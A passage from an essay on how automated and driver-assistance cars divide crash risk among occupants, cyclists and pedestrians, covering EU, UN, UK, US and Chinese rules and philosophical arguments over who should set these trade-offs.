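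The section also covers a more ordinary trade-off, when the car could continue only by breaking traffic law, for example by crossing a solid line to pass a parked van. The car must bring itself to a safe state. It can then propose a manoeuvre to a human supervisor, who decides whether to allow it. Gerdes and Thornton would instead let the software weigh such a violation against its other goals.

All this applies to vehicles that drive without a driver in approved areas, which is roughly Level 4.

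### The EU expert group on sharing risk

In 2020 an expert group advising the European Commission shifted the emphasis from dilemmas to everyday risk. Its chair, Jean-François Bonnefon, had co-written the best-known dilemma surveys. The group recommended that automated cars reduce harm overall, and that no category of road user face more risk than before. It also wanted cars to adapt to pedestrians and cyclists, rather than the reverse.

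The group doubted that anyone could regulate exactly what a car does in an unavoidable crash. It considered the car's behaviour acceptable if it followed from how the car distributes risk all the time, and if that distribution aims at greater safety and more equality between categories of road users.

Software that halved total injuries but injured more cyclists, as in the imaginary city, would fail the group's test. A regulator could find this out by counting crashes, without seeing the software's weights. But a system could pass even if cyclists remained in much more danger than car occupants, so the call for more equality goes further than the test.

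The recommendations are not binding.

### People inside and outside the car

The EU's binding requirements are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). It covers fully automated vehicles that carry people or goods within a set area or along a set route, and cars that park themselves. Annex II contains three provisions on whom the car protects in an emergency:

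- If a risk to one human life or another is unavoidable, the system must not apply "any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics".
- The protection of human life outside the vehicle "shall not be subordinated" to the protection of life inside it.
- The strategy for avoiding a collision or making it less severe "should" take account of how vulnerable the road users are.

The first provision closely follows the German law. The second forbids makers from putting passengers first, so they could not legally build a driverless car that follows the Mercedes manager's advice to "save the one in the car". A car complies if it treats every life equally or gives extra protection to people outside it.

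The provision on vulnerability is weaker than the other two because it uses "should" where they use "shall". It is also hard to reconcile with the ban on weighing personal characteristics, since age is what makes an old pedestrian more vulnerable than a young one. The most workable reading is probably that a car may leave more room for anyone on a bicycle and slow down near a school, but may not prioritize a child's life over an adult's when it has to endanger one of them.

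The selfish planner in the Munich tests, which counted only the occupant's risk, would be hard to defend under Annex II. But the annex does not specify whether to minimise total risk or equalise risk across people, or whether the number of people matters.

For normal driving, the wording is looser. The system must keep "appropriate distances", drive at "safe speeds" and give the highest priority to human life. Since all driving puts lives at some risk, the practical limit is the ban on "unreasonable risk", which the European Commission defines as a higher overall risk to occupants and other road users than a manually driven vehicle would create in comparable conditions. Because this test compares overall risk, the software that injured more cyclists but fewer people altogether could pass. The maker defines the criteria for acceptable risk, taking account of accident data and of how careful,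 competent people drive.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules in March 2026 but left these provisions unchanged. It added requirements for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. Such a car must avoid all collisions with people who cross its path. But the maker specifies the "smallest relevant object", the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. The maker therefore initially decides how small a child the car must detect, although the approval authority sets the criteria for passing the tests.

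Few vehicles come under the regulation so far. The European Commission describes a scheme for selling fully automated vehicles that allows at most 1,500 registrations of each type a year. The Commission has started to lift that limit, but only for valet parking.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle standards adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems. Both cover Levels 3 to 5 and share a technical basis, but they differ in legal force (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). UN Regulation 185 binds the countries that apply it, which will probably include the EU members and Japan, and those countries recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China.

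Sources disagree about when the rules take effect. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, they were expected to enter into force in about a month. But a formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object to Regulation 185. Unless more than a fifth of them do, it will enter into force around 30 January 2027. Under the procedure in NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the June vote was enough to establish Global Technical Regulation 26, but each country still has to decide whether to put it into its own law.

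Both sets of rules require an automated driving system to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver. The maker must show this in a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence. For example, the maker might claim that its car overtakes cyclists safely, argue that the planner always keeps a certain distance, and support this with simulations and track measurements. After approval, the maker must monitor its cars and report safety problems. The cars must also record safety-related data in a standard format, and the maker must supply the information needed to interpret it.

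The UN has not settled what a competent and careful driver does. GlobalAutoRegs summarises proposed guidance that would have makers explain how they determined this, without presuming any method better than another. One maker could judge its cars against the crash record of a selected group of drivers, and another against a list of good driving behaviours. Their definitions of a careful driver might then differ in how much room to leave cyclists. The UN forum is due to adopt the guidance in March 2027.

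The rules do not appear to specify how a car should divide harm between people. The main duties in the draft, as quoted in Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), are that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision" and that, when a collision is unavoidable, the system "shall aim to mitigate its severity". Neither duty specifies whose injuries matter more, and Sidley mentions no equivalent of the EU's provision on people inside and outside the car. The last changes before the vote concerned editing, fallback manoeuvres and data recording, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026).

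A duty not to cause collisions can still affect who gets hurt. Like Mobileye's RSS, it seems to favour hitting a careless pedestrian over swerving into an oncoming vehicle, since the car would arguably cause only the collision with the vehicle. UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 cars, similarly requires the car to avoid a collision if it can do so safely "without causing another one", according to Lexploria's copy.

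The experts also discussed whether harm to animals should count. In May 2026 a group called Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of "other road user". According to GlobalAutoRegs, some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the experts put off the question. The draft already described animals' behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, but mainly so that cars could anticipate it.

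A working group will begin the next phase on 7 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to propose amendments. Japan wants it to consider special provisions for end-to-end models, because investigators may be unable to reproduce what such a model did or find out why, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The European Commission is studying warning signs that appear before crashes. In data with 1,402 crashes, a measure based on the distance to the vehicle ahead would rank a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen normal drive 88.3 percent of the time. A similar measure for gaps to cyclists could reveal a dangerous setting before it injured anyone.

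### Britain's ten principles

The UK government's draft of June 2026 comes closest to making the EU expert group's ideas part of the approval process. When the transport secretary decides whether a self-driving car is safe enough for British roads, the law requires "particular regard" to a statement of safety principles. The draft has ten, which in short require the car to:

1. follow traffic law and the Highway Code
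2. stay under control at all times
3. anticipate hazards and respond to them
4. adapt to the road and the weather
5. behave predictably
6. improve road safety for all
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk
8. interact safely with the emergency services
9. drive itself only within the limits of its design
10. suit the territory where it operates

Under Principle 6, the car should minimise risk to its occupants and others while "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The government also writes that improving overall safety should not increase the risk to any group. This is stricter, because it would rule out even a proportionate increase. In the imaginary city, six more cyclists and 56 fewer car occupants were injured. A cyclists' organisation would call that disproportionate, while a maker might call it a very good exchange,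 and the draft provides no formula for deciding between them.

Under Principle 10, any data on human drivers used to judge a car's safety should come from comparable places and sufficiently represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and obey traffic rules. This would exclude a benchmark based on drivers who roll through stop signs. It is less clear whether the principle limits the data a maker uses for training. A network trained mostly on American drivers might still be acceptable if it drove well by British standards.

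The government set the safety standard at "careful and competent", the same level as the UN's. It considers this higher than the standard of the average driver, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought the standard too low for machines that don't get tired. The government replied that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard, and that aiming for one could delay safer cars. The risk of delay is a serious argument, but the lack of a definition is a weaker one because the same consultation produced no clear definition of careful and competent driving either.

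The government also rejected a numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. It argued that British trials would be too small to test one, that crash data vary in quality between areas, and that crashes can be counted only after a car is on the road. Suppose that careful drivers cause one serious injury every 20 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that its cars do no worse, a company whose cars had injured nobody would need about

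3 × 20 million = 60 million miles

If cyclists suffer a fifth of those injuries, showing the same for cyclists alone would take 300 million miles of driving, more than the 200 million Waymo says it has passed. This shortage of data will also make it hard to check principle 6 with crash statistics, so officials will have to rely on tests of how the car behaves.

The principles were still a draft when the consultation closed in September.

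### The United States and China

The United States has no federal safety standard for automated driving systems. American vehicle standards must be specific and objective, and makers certify their own cars, so a safety case that an authority must judge fits poorly. Sidley thinks the country "almost certainly" won't turn the UN text into federal rules. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority over these systems and replace differing state rules with a federal framework.

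On 31 July 2026 NHTSA started to update its voluntary guidance instead, and it is taking comments until 31 July 2027. GlobalAutoRegs lists possible chapters, including ones on safety cases, roadworks, driving skills and behaviour after a crash, but none specifically about dividing risk among road users. For now, American authorities mostly correct a trade-off after the cars are on the road, as NHTSA did with Tesla's rolling stops and the Florida jury did with Autopilot.

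China helped to write the UN rules and is preparing its own. Its representative told the UN group in January 2026 that the national regulation builds on the UN draft but adds more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). China has also done more than the United States to regulate Level 2 driver assistance. In September 2025 its industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard that includes tests of the system and requires monitoring of the driver's attention. The draft deals more with whether the car can handle a situation and whether the driver is watching than with how the car divides risk.

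### What applies to a Level 2 car

Ordinary traffic law is more precise than any of the new rules about one trade-off, how much room to leave when overtaking a cyclist. German law requires at least 1.5 metres in a town and 2 metres elsewhere. Britain's Highway Code advises at least 1.5 metres at up to 30 mph, and more at higher speeds. Annex II requires a fully automated vehicle to obey the traffic rules of the country it drives in, so in Germany its software has to keep the required distances. In a Level 2 car, the driver is responsible for keeping them.

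| Trade-off | Fully automated vehicle in the EU | Level 2 car in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex and similar traits | The software may not weigh them in an emergency | Apparently no rule |
| Occupants against people outside | The software may not put occupants first in an emergency | Apparently no rule |
| Many people against few | Left open | Left open |
| Room for a cyclist | Traffic law, which the software must obey | Traffic law, which the driver must obey |
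| When to brake for an uncertain object | The maker decides, but the car must avoid foreseeable collisions | The maker decides, but the car must pass braking tests |
| Risk against time saved | Speed limits, and no more overall risk than with a human driver | Speed limits, which the driver must obey |

The braking tests are the main exception at Level 2, because they measure what the car does regardless of who is supervising. The American braking standard will work the same way if it takes effect. According to EUR-Lex, UN Regulation 171 applies in the EU only to cars fitted with driver assistance. Its requirements are mostly meant to keep the driver attentive and the system within its limits.

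In Europe, a maker could therefore probably sell a Level 2 car whose planner counted only the occupants' risk, as long as the car passed its safety tests. The same planner in a driverless taxi would conflict with Annex II. Human supervision is the usual justification for treating the Level 2 car differently, although the supervising driver can't see how the planner weighs a cyclist's life and usually has no setting to change it.

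## Who should set the trade-offs

Carmakers set the trade-offs that the law leaves open, mostly because nobody else has taken on the job. Philosophers have argued for more than a decade about whether owners or governments should set them instead. They were usually thinking of unavoidable crashes in fully self-driving cars, but most of their arguments also apply to how much room a supervised car leaves a cyclist.

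### The owner

In Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014), the philosopher Jason Millar used the tunnel problem to argue that owners should set the trade-offs. A self-driving car is approaching a narrow tunnel on a single-lane mountain road when a child runs out, trips and falls in front of the entrance. The car can hit the child, or swerve into the wall beside the tunnel and kill its passenger.

Millar thinks no single answer is right for everybody when a car can save a child only by killing its passenger. A very old driver, for example, might always choose to die for the child, while others might not. Millar treats this as an end-of-life decision for the passenger, and medicine leaves such decisions to the patient. A doctor may recommend chemotherapy but may not impose it, and a dying patient can refuse resuscitation. Millar calls it "paternalism by design" when an engineer decides for the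 driver. Millar would consult owners only about choices serious enough to need their consent, since asking about everything would make the cars impossible to build.

The Open Roboethics Initiative, a research group, asked readers of a robotics website who should decide in the tunnel problem. The passenger was chosen by 44 percent, lawmakers by 33 percent, and the designer or manufacturer by 12 percent. These readers don't represent the general public, but the low support for manufacturers is notable because manufacturers make most of these decisions now.

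The medical analogy is flawed because a patient who refuses chemotherapy risks their own life, while a passenger who refuses to swerve kills the child. A reader of the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *The Tunnel Problem* suggested a closer comparison, in which two patients need the same organ and the doctors let one of them decide who gets it.

The post, by the philosopher Roger Crisp, questions the claim that the problem has no right answer. Millar would not let an owner choose a car that swerves only to avoid males. Crisp argues that if some answers are plainly wrong, there may also be a right one that we don't yet know. Some people think it is wrong for a driver to kill the child, but few think it is wrong for a driver to die saving the child. Other things being equal, programming the car to swerve is therefore less likely to be wrong. Crisp admits that people might then step in front of cars to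 make them swerve.

Crisp generalizes too quickly from drivers to cars. People admire a driver who swerves because the driver chose the sacrifice, but a passenger whose car swerves automatically has made no such choice. This somewhat supports Millar's view that the passenger should have a say.

### The ethical knob

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, worked out how such a choice could operate. Their simplest knob has three positions: altruist, impartial and egoist. A finer version lets the passenger choose a weight x, between 0 and 1, for their own life, which leaves 1 − x for the life of a person outside. Let p_in be the probability that swerving kills the passenger, and p_out the probability that driving on kills the other person. The car swerves when

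x × p_in < (1 − x) × p_out

Suppose p_in is 0.5 and p_out is 0.9. A passenger who chooses x = 0.6 counts their own life as 1.5 times as important as the other person's. The car compares 0.30 with 0.36 and swerves. If p_out were 0.7, it would compare 0.30 with 0.28 and drive on, although an impartial car would still swerve.

At an extreme setting of x = 0.99, the car would kill someone outside for certain rather than expose its passenger to a 2 percent chance of death. Contissa and colleagues want legislators or courts to limit how far a setting can favor the passenger. If a maker sold a knob that allowed illegal settings, both the maker and the passenger would be liable.

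The knob also has a legal purpose. Many legal systems have a defence called necessity, which excuses people who harm someone else to escape a danger they did not cause. A human driver who hits a pedestrian to avoid dying may be able to use it. A programmer is in no danger, so the defence is doubtful, especially if the software kills several people to save one. Contissa and colleagues argue that the knob restores the defence, because the person who chose the setting is the one whose life is at stake. That person might still owe compensation, and insurers could charge more for an egoist setting.

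This part of the proposal is weak. Under the proposal's own definition, necessity requires a present danger, and a passenger who turns a dial in the driveway is not in danger. An egoist setting on a driverless car would also conflict with the EU rule against putting occupants first.

### One setting for everybody

Two other philosophers, Gogoll and Müller, think personal settings would leave everybody worse off, including the owners. They see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by choosing selfishly, whatever the others do, but everyone ends up worse off than if they had all cooperated.

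Suppose that two groups of owners face these yearly deaths per 100,000 people, depending on their settings. The numbers are invented.

| | Group B impartial | Group B selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Group A impartial | A: 4, B: 4 | A: 8, B: 3 |
| Group A selfish | A: 3, B: 8 | A: 6, B: 6 |

If group B chooses the impartial setting, group A can cut its deaths from 4 to 3 by choosing the selfish one. If group B chooses the selfish setting, group A can cut its deaths from 8 to 6 by doing the same. Group B faces the same incentives, so both choose the selfish setting and suffer 6 deaths each, instead of the 4 each they would suffer if both chose the impartial one.

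The problem gets worse with many owners. Let s be the share of owners who have chosen the selfish setting, and suppose that risks rise steadily with s. An impartial owner's risk is then 4 + 4s, and a selfish owner's is 3 + 3s. Switching to the selfish setting lowers an owner's risk by 1 + s, so the incentive to switch grows as more owners do. No owner can fix this alone, because switching back to the impartial setting would only increase their own risk.

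A mandatory setting removes the temptation for owners to protect themselves at others' expense. Gogoll and Müller think it should minimise total harm, even though it would sometimes sacrifice the car's own passenger. They argue that owners should accept this because owners don't know in advance which side of a crash they will be on, and 4 deaths are better than 6.

It is uncertain whether real cars create a dilemma this severe. In the Munich simulations, the selfish planner protected its own car only slightly better than the ethical one did, so an owner would gain little by choosing it. However, the simulations never put two selfish cars on the same road. Surveys about ordinary risks also suggest that many people would not choose the selfish setting.

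Pedestrians have no setting to choose. Suppose that when both groups of owners were selfish, each suffered only 3 deaths, because their cars had shifted the danger to people on foot. The owners would agree on the selfish setting, and nothing in the game would count against it. Gogoll and Müller leave open whether pedestrians belong among the people whose harm the setting should minimise. The owners' self-interest can justify a rule between owners, but protecting everyone else needs a separate argument.

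Contissa and colleagues, like Bonnefon and colleagues, worry that a compulsory impartial setting would put buyers off. *Autonomous Vehicles and Ethical Settings* proposes a hybrid in which the law sets the defaults. Many people never change a default, but as with Tesla's Sloth profile, a default offers little protection from those who do change it.

A better compromise might be for the law to limit how much a car's settings can favor its owner, while letting owners choose to take more risk themselves to protect others. Millar's old driver could then save the child, but no owner could make themselves safer by putting a cyclist at more risk than the law allows. The owner's passengers would still need protection, since a parent who chose to take more risk would also endanger the children in the back seat.

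*No ethics settings for autonomous vehicles* rejects both personal and mandatory settings, arguing that programming a car to choose one life over another does serious moral damage whoever makes the choice. Having no setting might work in the tunnel case, where the car could brake in a straight line, but it can't work for passing distance, because a car that overtakes a cyclist has to leave some gap.

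### The maker

Carmakers have the best practical claim to set the trade-offs. They know what their sensors can distinguish, and they receive records of near misses. They can also correct a bad setting with a software update, while an international regulation takes years. If a legislature fixed the confidence score at which a car must brake, the number would be out of date as soon as the maker improved its detector.

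But the maker's customer is inside the car. Christoph von Hugo's advice to "save the one in the car" came from an October 2016 interview with *Car and Driver* about Mercedes's future self-driving cars. According to *Mercedes-Benz's Self-Driving Cars Would Choose Passenger Lives Over Bystanders* (Morris, 2016), he added that even if the car sacrificed itself to spare people outside, nobody could know what would happen to them next.

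Within days the company withdrew the remark and said the magazine had misquoted von Hugo. Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians* reproduces the statement from Daimler, then Mercedes's parent company. Daimler said programmers were not entitled to weigh the value of human lives, that it had never decided in favour of occupants, and that German law would forbid such a decision. It promised to implement the law and "what is deemed to be socially acceptable".

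Jalopnik thought that if Mercedes protected its occupants, people would picture the rich running over the poor, and if it protected pedestrians, nobody would buy the car. Daimler avoided the choice by leaving the moral question to society. That is reasonable for the tunnel problem, but it helps less in ordinary traffic, where engineers have to choose a passing distance before society has expressed a view. Neither the remark nor the retraction shows how Mercedes's software divides risk.

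Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, argues that makers have a duty in setting these trade-offs even if the law doesn't address them. "Hybrid traffic" means self-driving and human-driven cars on the same roads. In one of Berkey's cases, a bus on a cliff road has swerved around an animal into the lane of a self-driving car. If the car stays in its lane, the bus driver will almost certainly swerve back, with a 90 percent chance of taking all 31 people on board over the cliff. If the car drives into the rock wall instead, its single occupant has a 10 percent chance of dying. A car that always put its occupant first would stay in its lane, even though that would lead to about 28 expected deaths, compared with about 0.1 from hitting the wall.

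Berkey expects self-driving cars to be expensive at first. If the cars favour their occupants, richer people will move the dangers of the road onto people who can't afford one. Berkey proposes spreading risk as equally as possible among everyone motor vehicles might harm, unless there is a compelling moral reason not to. Reducing total harm is one such reason. Another is that drivers bring far more danger to the road than pedestrians and cyclists do, so the people in cars should bear more of it. It may therefore be wrong for a car to swerve into one pedestrian even to save several occupants.

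One objection is that carmakers already sell large SUVs, which protect the people inside and endanger those in smaller cars. Berkey replies that this is troubling too, and that people overlook it because making most products safer for the buyer doesn't make them more dangerous for anyone else.

Berkey acknowledges a serious weakness in this duty. Every maker must refrain from being the first to sell a car that systematically favours its occupants, but once one company does so, it is probably permissible for the others to follow, because holding back would lose them customers without making the roads any fairer. The makers are then in much the same position as the owners in the game. An industry standard could help, but Gogoll and Müller doubt that carmakers around the world would agree on one that their customers disliked. Ideally, Berkey would have the law settle the matter.

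The argument about wealth is weaker for driver assistance, which is already common in new cars, but it is still strong for people who walk or cycle because they can't afford a car.

### The public and its regulators

A government can set rules for every maker at once, and unlike makers it answers to pedestrians as well as customers. Himmelreich (2020), in *Ethics of Technology needs more Political Philosophy*, gives the example of left turns across oncoming traffic. The risk of each turn is negligible, but anyone who designs a large fleet must decide whether its cars should make such turns. If one turn in ten million injured somebody, a fleet that made 100 million turns a year would injure ten people annually. The decision predictably affects many strangers, so it is more like setting a speed limit than making a private choice.

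A regulator shouldn't adopt a rule just because most people in a survey favor it. In some countries, Moral Machine visitors strongly preferred to save people of high status. Following that preference would be unfair however many people shared it. Surveys can still show which rules people would find intolerable and inform a choice among settings that are all defensible, such as how much time drivers should lose to give cyclists more room.

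A British research project shows how hard the answers can be to use. According to the Rees Jeffreys Road Fund, a road charity, people in the project's workshops and surveys broadly agreed that self-driving vehicles should protect all road users equally and take no risks to save time or money. Taken literally, the second rule would stop all traffic, because a car could always reduce the risk by going more slowly. Workshop participants also strongly suggested that the vehicles must always obey the rules of the road, but survey respondents who had to choose between breaking a rule and causing an injury preferred to minimise harm. These answers may be consistent, because people can support a rule in general and still want an exception when they see that following it would injure someone.

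Countries that disagree could each set their own trade-offs, as they already do with speed limits, and a car could change its settings at the border. This seems right for choices between risk and convenience but wrong for protection against discrimination, since a pedestrian's life is worth no less on the other side of the border. Under mutual recognition, however, countries accept another authority's approval of a car, so that authority's judgement about acceptable risk can take effect in places whose voters never chose it.

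### Principles that everybody could accept

Some philosophers want to derive the settings from principles instead of counting votes. Schmidt and Brändle, at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, accept that reasonable people will keep disagreeing about morality. They would start from moral beliefs that people with different outlooks share and organise them through public reasoning, which is John Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus. They explain how to justify a setting but don't yet propose one.

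In *Ethics for Robots*, Derek Leben argues that engineers should solve the problem of cooperation directly rather than copy people's moral instincts, which evolved to help self-interested creatures cooperate. Rawls did this by imagining people who choose the rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they will turn out to be. Rawls thought they would choose maximin, the rule that Leben adopts and that is behind the Munich planner's worst-off term.

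Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) applies Leben's rule to a car that can either brake and still hit four pedestrians or swerve into a wall.

| | Passenger's chance of survival | Each pedestrian's chance of survival | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 99% | 5% | 3.81 |
| Swerve | 1% | 99% | 1.03 |

The car finds the lowest chance of survival anyone would have under each option, which is 5 percent if it brakes and 1 percent if it swerves. It chooses the option where this lowest chance is higher, so it brakes and probably kills four people instead of one. If the two percentages were swapped, it would swerve. When the lowest chances are equal, the car compares the next-lowest ones, and if all the chances are equal, it picks at random.

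Leben replies that any moral rule gives strange results in some cases if a machine follows it consistently. That is true, but this result follows from a difference of four percentage points, which no car could estimate reliably.

Contissa and colleagues have a deeper objection. Suppose that driving on gives one pedestrian a 90 percent chance of dying, while swerving gives each of three bystanders a 60 percent chance. Maximin favours swerving, because 60 percent is better than 90. But someone behind the veil, who is equally likely to be any of the four, faces a risk of

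0.9 / 4 = 22.5 percent if the car drives on

3 × 0.6 / 4 = 45 percent if it swerves

A sensible person would want the car to drive on. Here the veil of ignorance supports minimising expected deaths rather than maximin, which it was supposed to support.

This objection works only if people are equally likely to be in each position. Many people drive, cycle and walk at different times in their lives, and a rule that minimises total injuries is in their interest. But averaging over everybody hides the fact that a child who walks to school every day, or an adult who never travels by car, bears the risks of driving without the convenience.

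Under contractualism, a theory associated with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, a rule is acceptable only if no one could reasonably reject it. Contractualists compare complaints one person at a time. Suppose a closer passing distance saves a million drivers three seconds each and breaks one cyclist's leg. The drivers save 833 hours in total, but no single driver's complaint about losing three seconds compares with the cyclist's complaint about a broken leg, so a contractualist would favour the wider passing distance.

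This reasoning would forbid most driving if it were applied strictly to every injury that is bound to happen to somebody. Contractualists can avoid that by comparing the risks people face beforehand, since each cyclist has only a small chance of being hurt and also benefits from deliveries and ambulances. But this comparison may also make the closer pass acceptable again if the risk is small enough. Much of the dispute about dividing risk is about whether a small chance of injury for each of many people counts as many small complaints or as one serious complaint by someone who can't yet be identified.

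Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, starts from responsibility instead. Lawlor argues that a car should not swerve to avoid someone in its path unless it can do so without putting others at risk, even if diverting the trolley would be right in the standard trolley problem. On the two-lane road, waiting behind the cyclist until the truck has passed would follow this rule. But almost every steering movement puts somebody at slightly more risk, so someone would still have to decide how much risk counts.

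### Whether secrecy is itself a wrong

Perhaps makers wrong other road users by keeping the trade-offs secret, even if the settings are good. The medical analogy is more helpful here than in the tunnel case. A surgeon who hides a risk wrongs the patient even if the operation succeeds, because the patient had a claim to know. A cyclist can't consent to every passing car, but can at least ask for the reasons behind a risk someone else chose. If the maker hides the setting, the cyclist can't object to it, campaign against it or avoid the road.

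A maker that chooses a passing distance for a whole fleet has a policy, and keeping it secret is more like keeping a traffic law secret than like keeping quiet about a habit. A defender of secrecy can answer that human drivers don't disclose their passing distances either, and nobody thinks this wrongs cyclists, but most human drivers have no policy to disclose. People also can't have the broad public debate that Daimler called for unless they can find out what they are debating.

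The maker owes people such as cyclists an account, in terms they can understand, of how the car behaves towards them. It does not have to disclose everything, such as source code, which is of little use to a cyclist. The case for disclosure is even stronger when software breaks traffic rules on purpose. *Ethics of automated vehicles* would allow such exceptions to reduce risk, but only with "appropriate transparency" about them.

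Publishing a dangerous setting doesn't make it acceptable, though. If a maker published a weight that unduly favored passengers over cyclists, cyclists would know about the danger but still face it.

### Lives saved and risk divided

A different objection is that attention to fairness leads to more deaths. *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (Slotkin, 2026) describes a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Traffic lights failed across a third of the city, and some Waymo taxis stopped at dark junctions to wait for confirmation from human staff. Nobody was hurt, but the blocked junctions made the news and a city supervisor called for a hearing. About 115 Americans die on an average day in crashes with human drivers, and those deaths rarely attract such attention.

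Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, blames a double standard for slowing the adoption of self-driving cars. Nearly all drivers think they are better than average, so they compare the software with an idealised version of themselves. According to Waymo's figures, the cars are much safer than human drivers for pedestrians, cyclists and occupants.

About 115 Americans die on the roads each day, or about 42,000 a year. If software could prevent half of these deaths, each month of delay would mean about 1,750 more deaths. A fairer setting that only moved a few deaths from cyclists to car occupants could not justify such a delay. Berkey agrees that we should take an unfair improvement for everyone if the only alternative were no improvement.

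But that is rarely the only choice, because a maker can update its cars to leave cyclists more room without taking them off the road. Berkey thinks buyers would accept a fairer car if they understood how much safer it was than driving themselves, although surveys about sacrificing passengers give some reason to doubt this. Fairness may also help adoption, because cyclists and pedestrians vote, and they have little reason to welcome software that gives their safety lower priority.

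Slotkin's argument is also about driverless taxis with a strong safety record. It doesn't automatically apply to driver assistance, where a human still has to catch the software's mistakes, or to a faster driving profile that saves no lives. For those systems, a maker that asks people outside the car to accept more risk should first have to show that the system is safer overall. A regulator could approve a system on that evidence, require injury figures for each type of road user, and order a change in the settings if one group's safety lagged behind that of the others.
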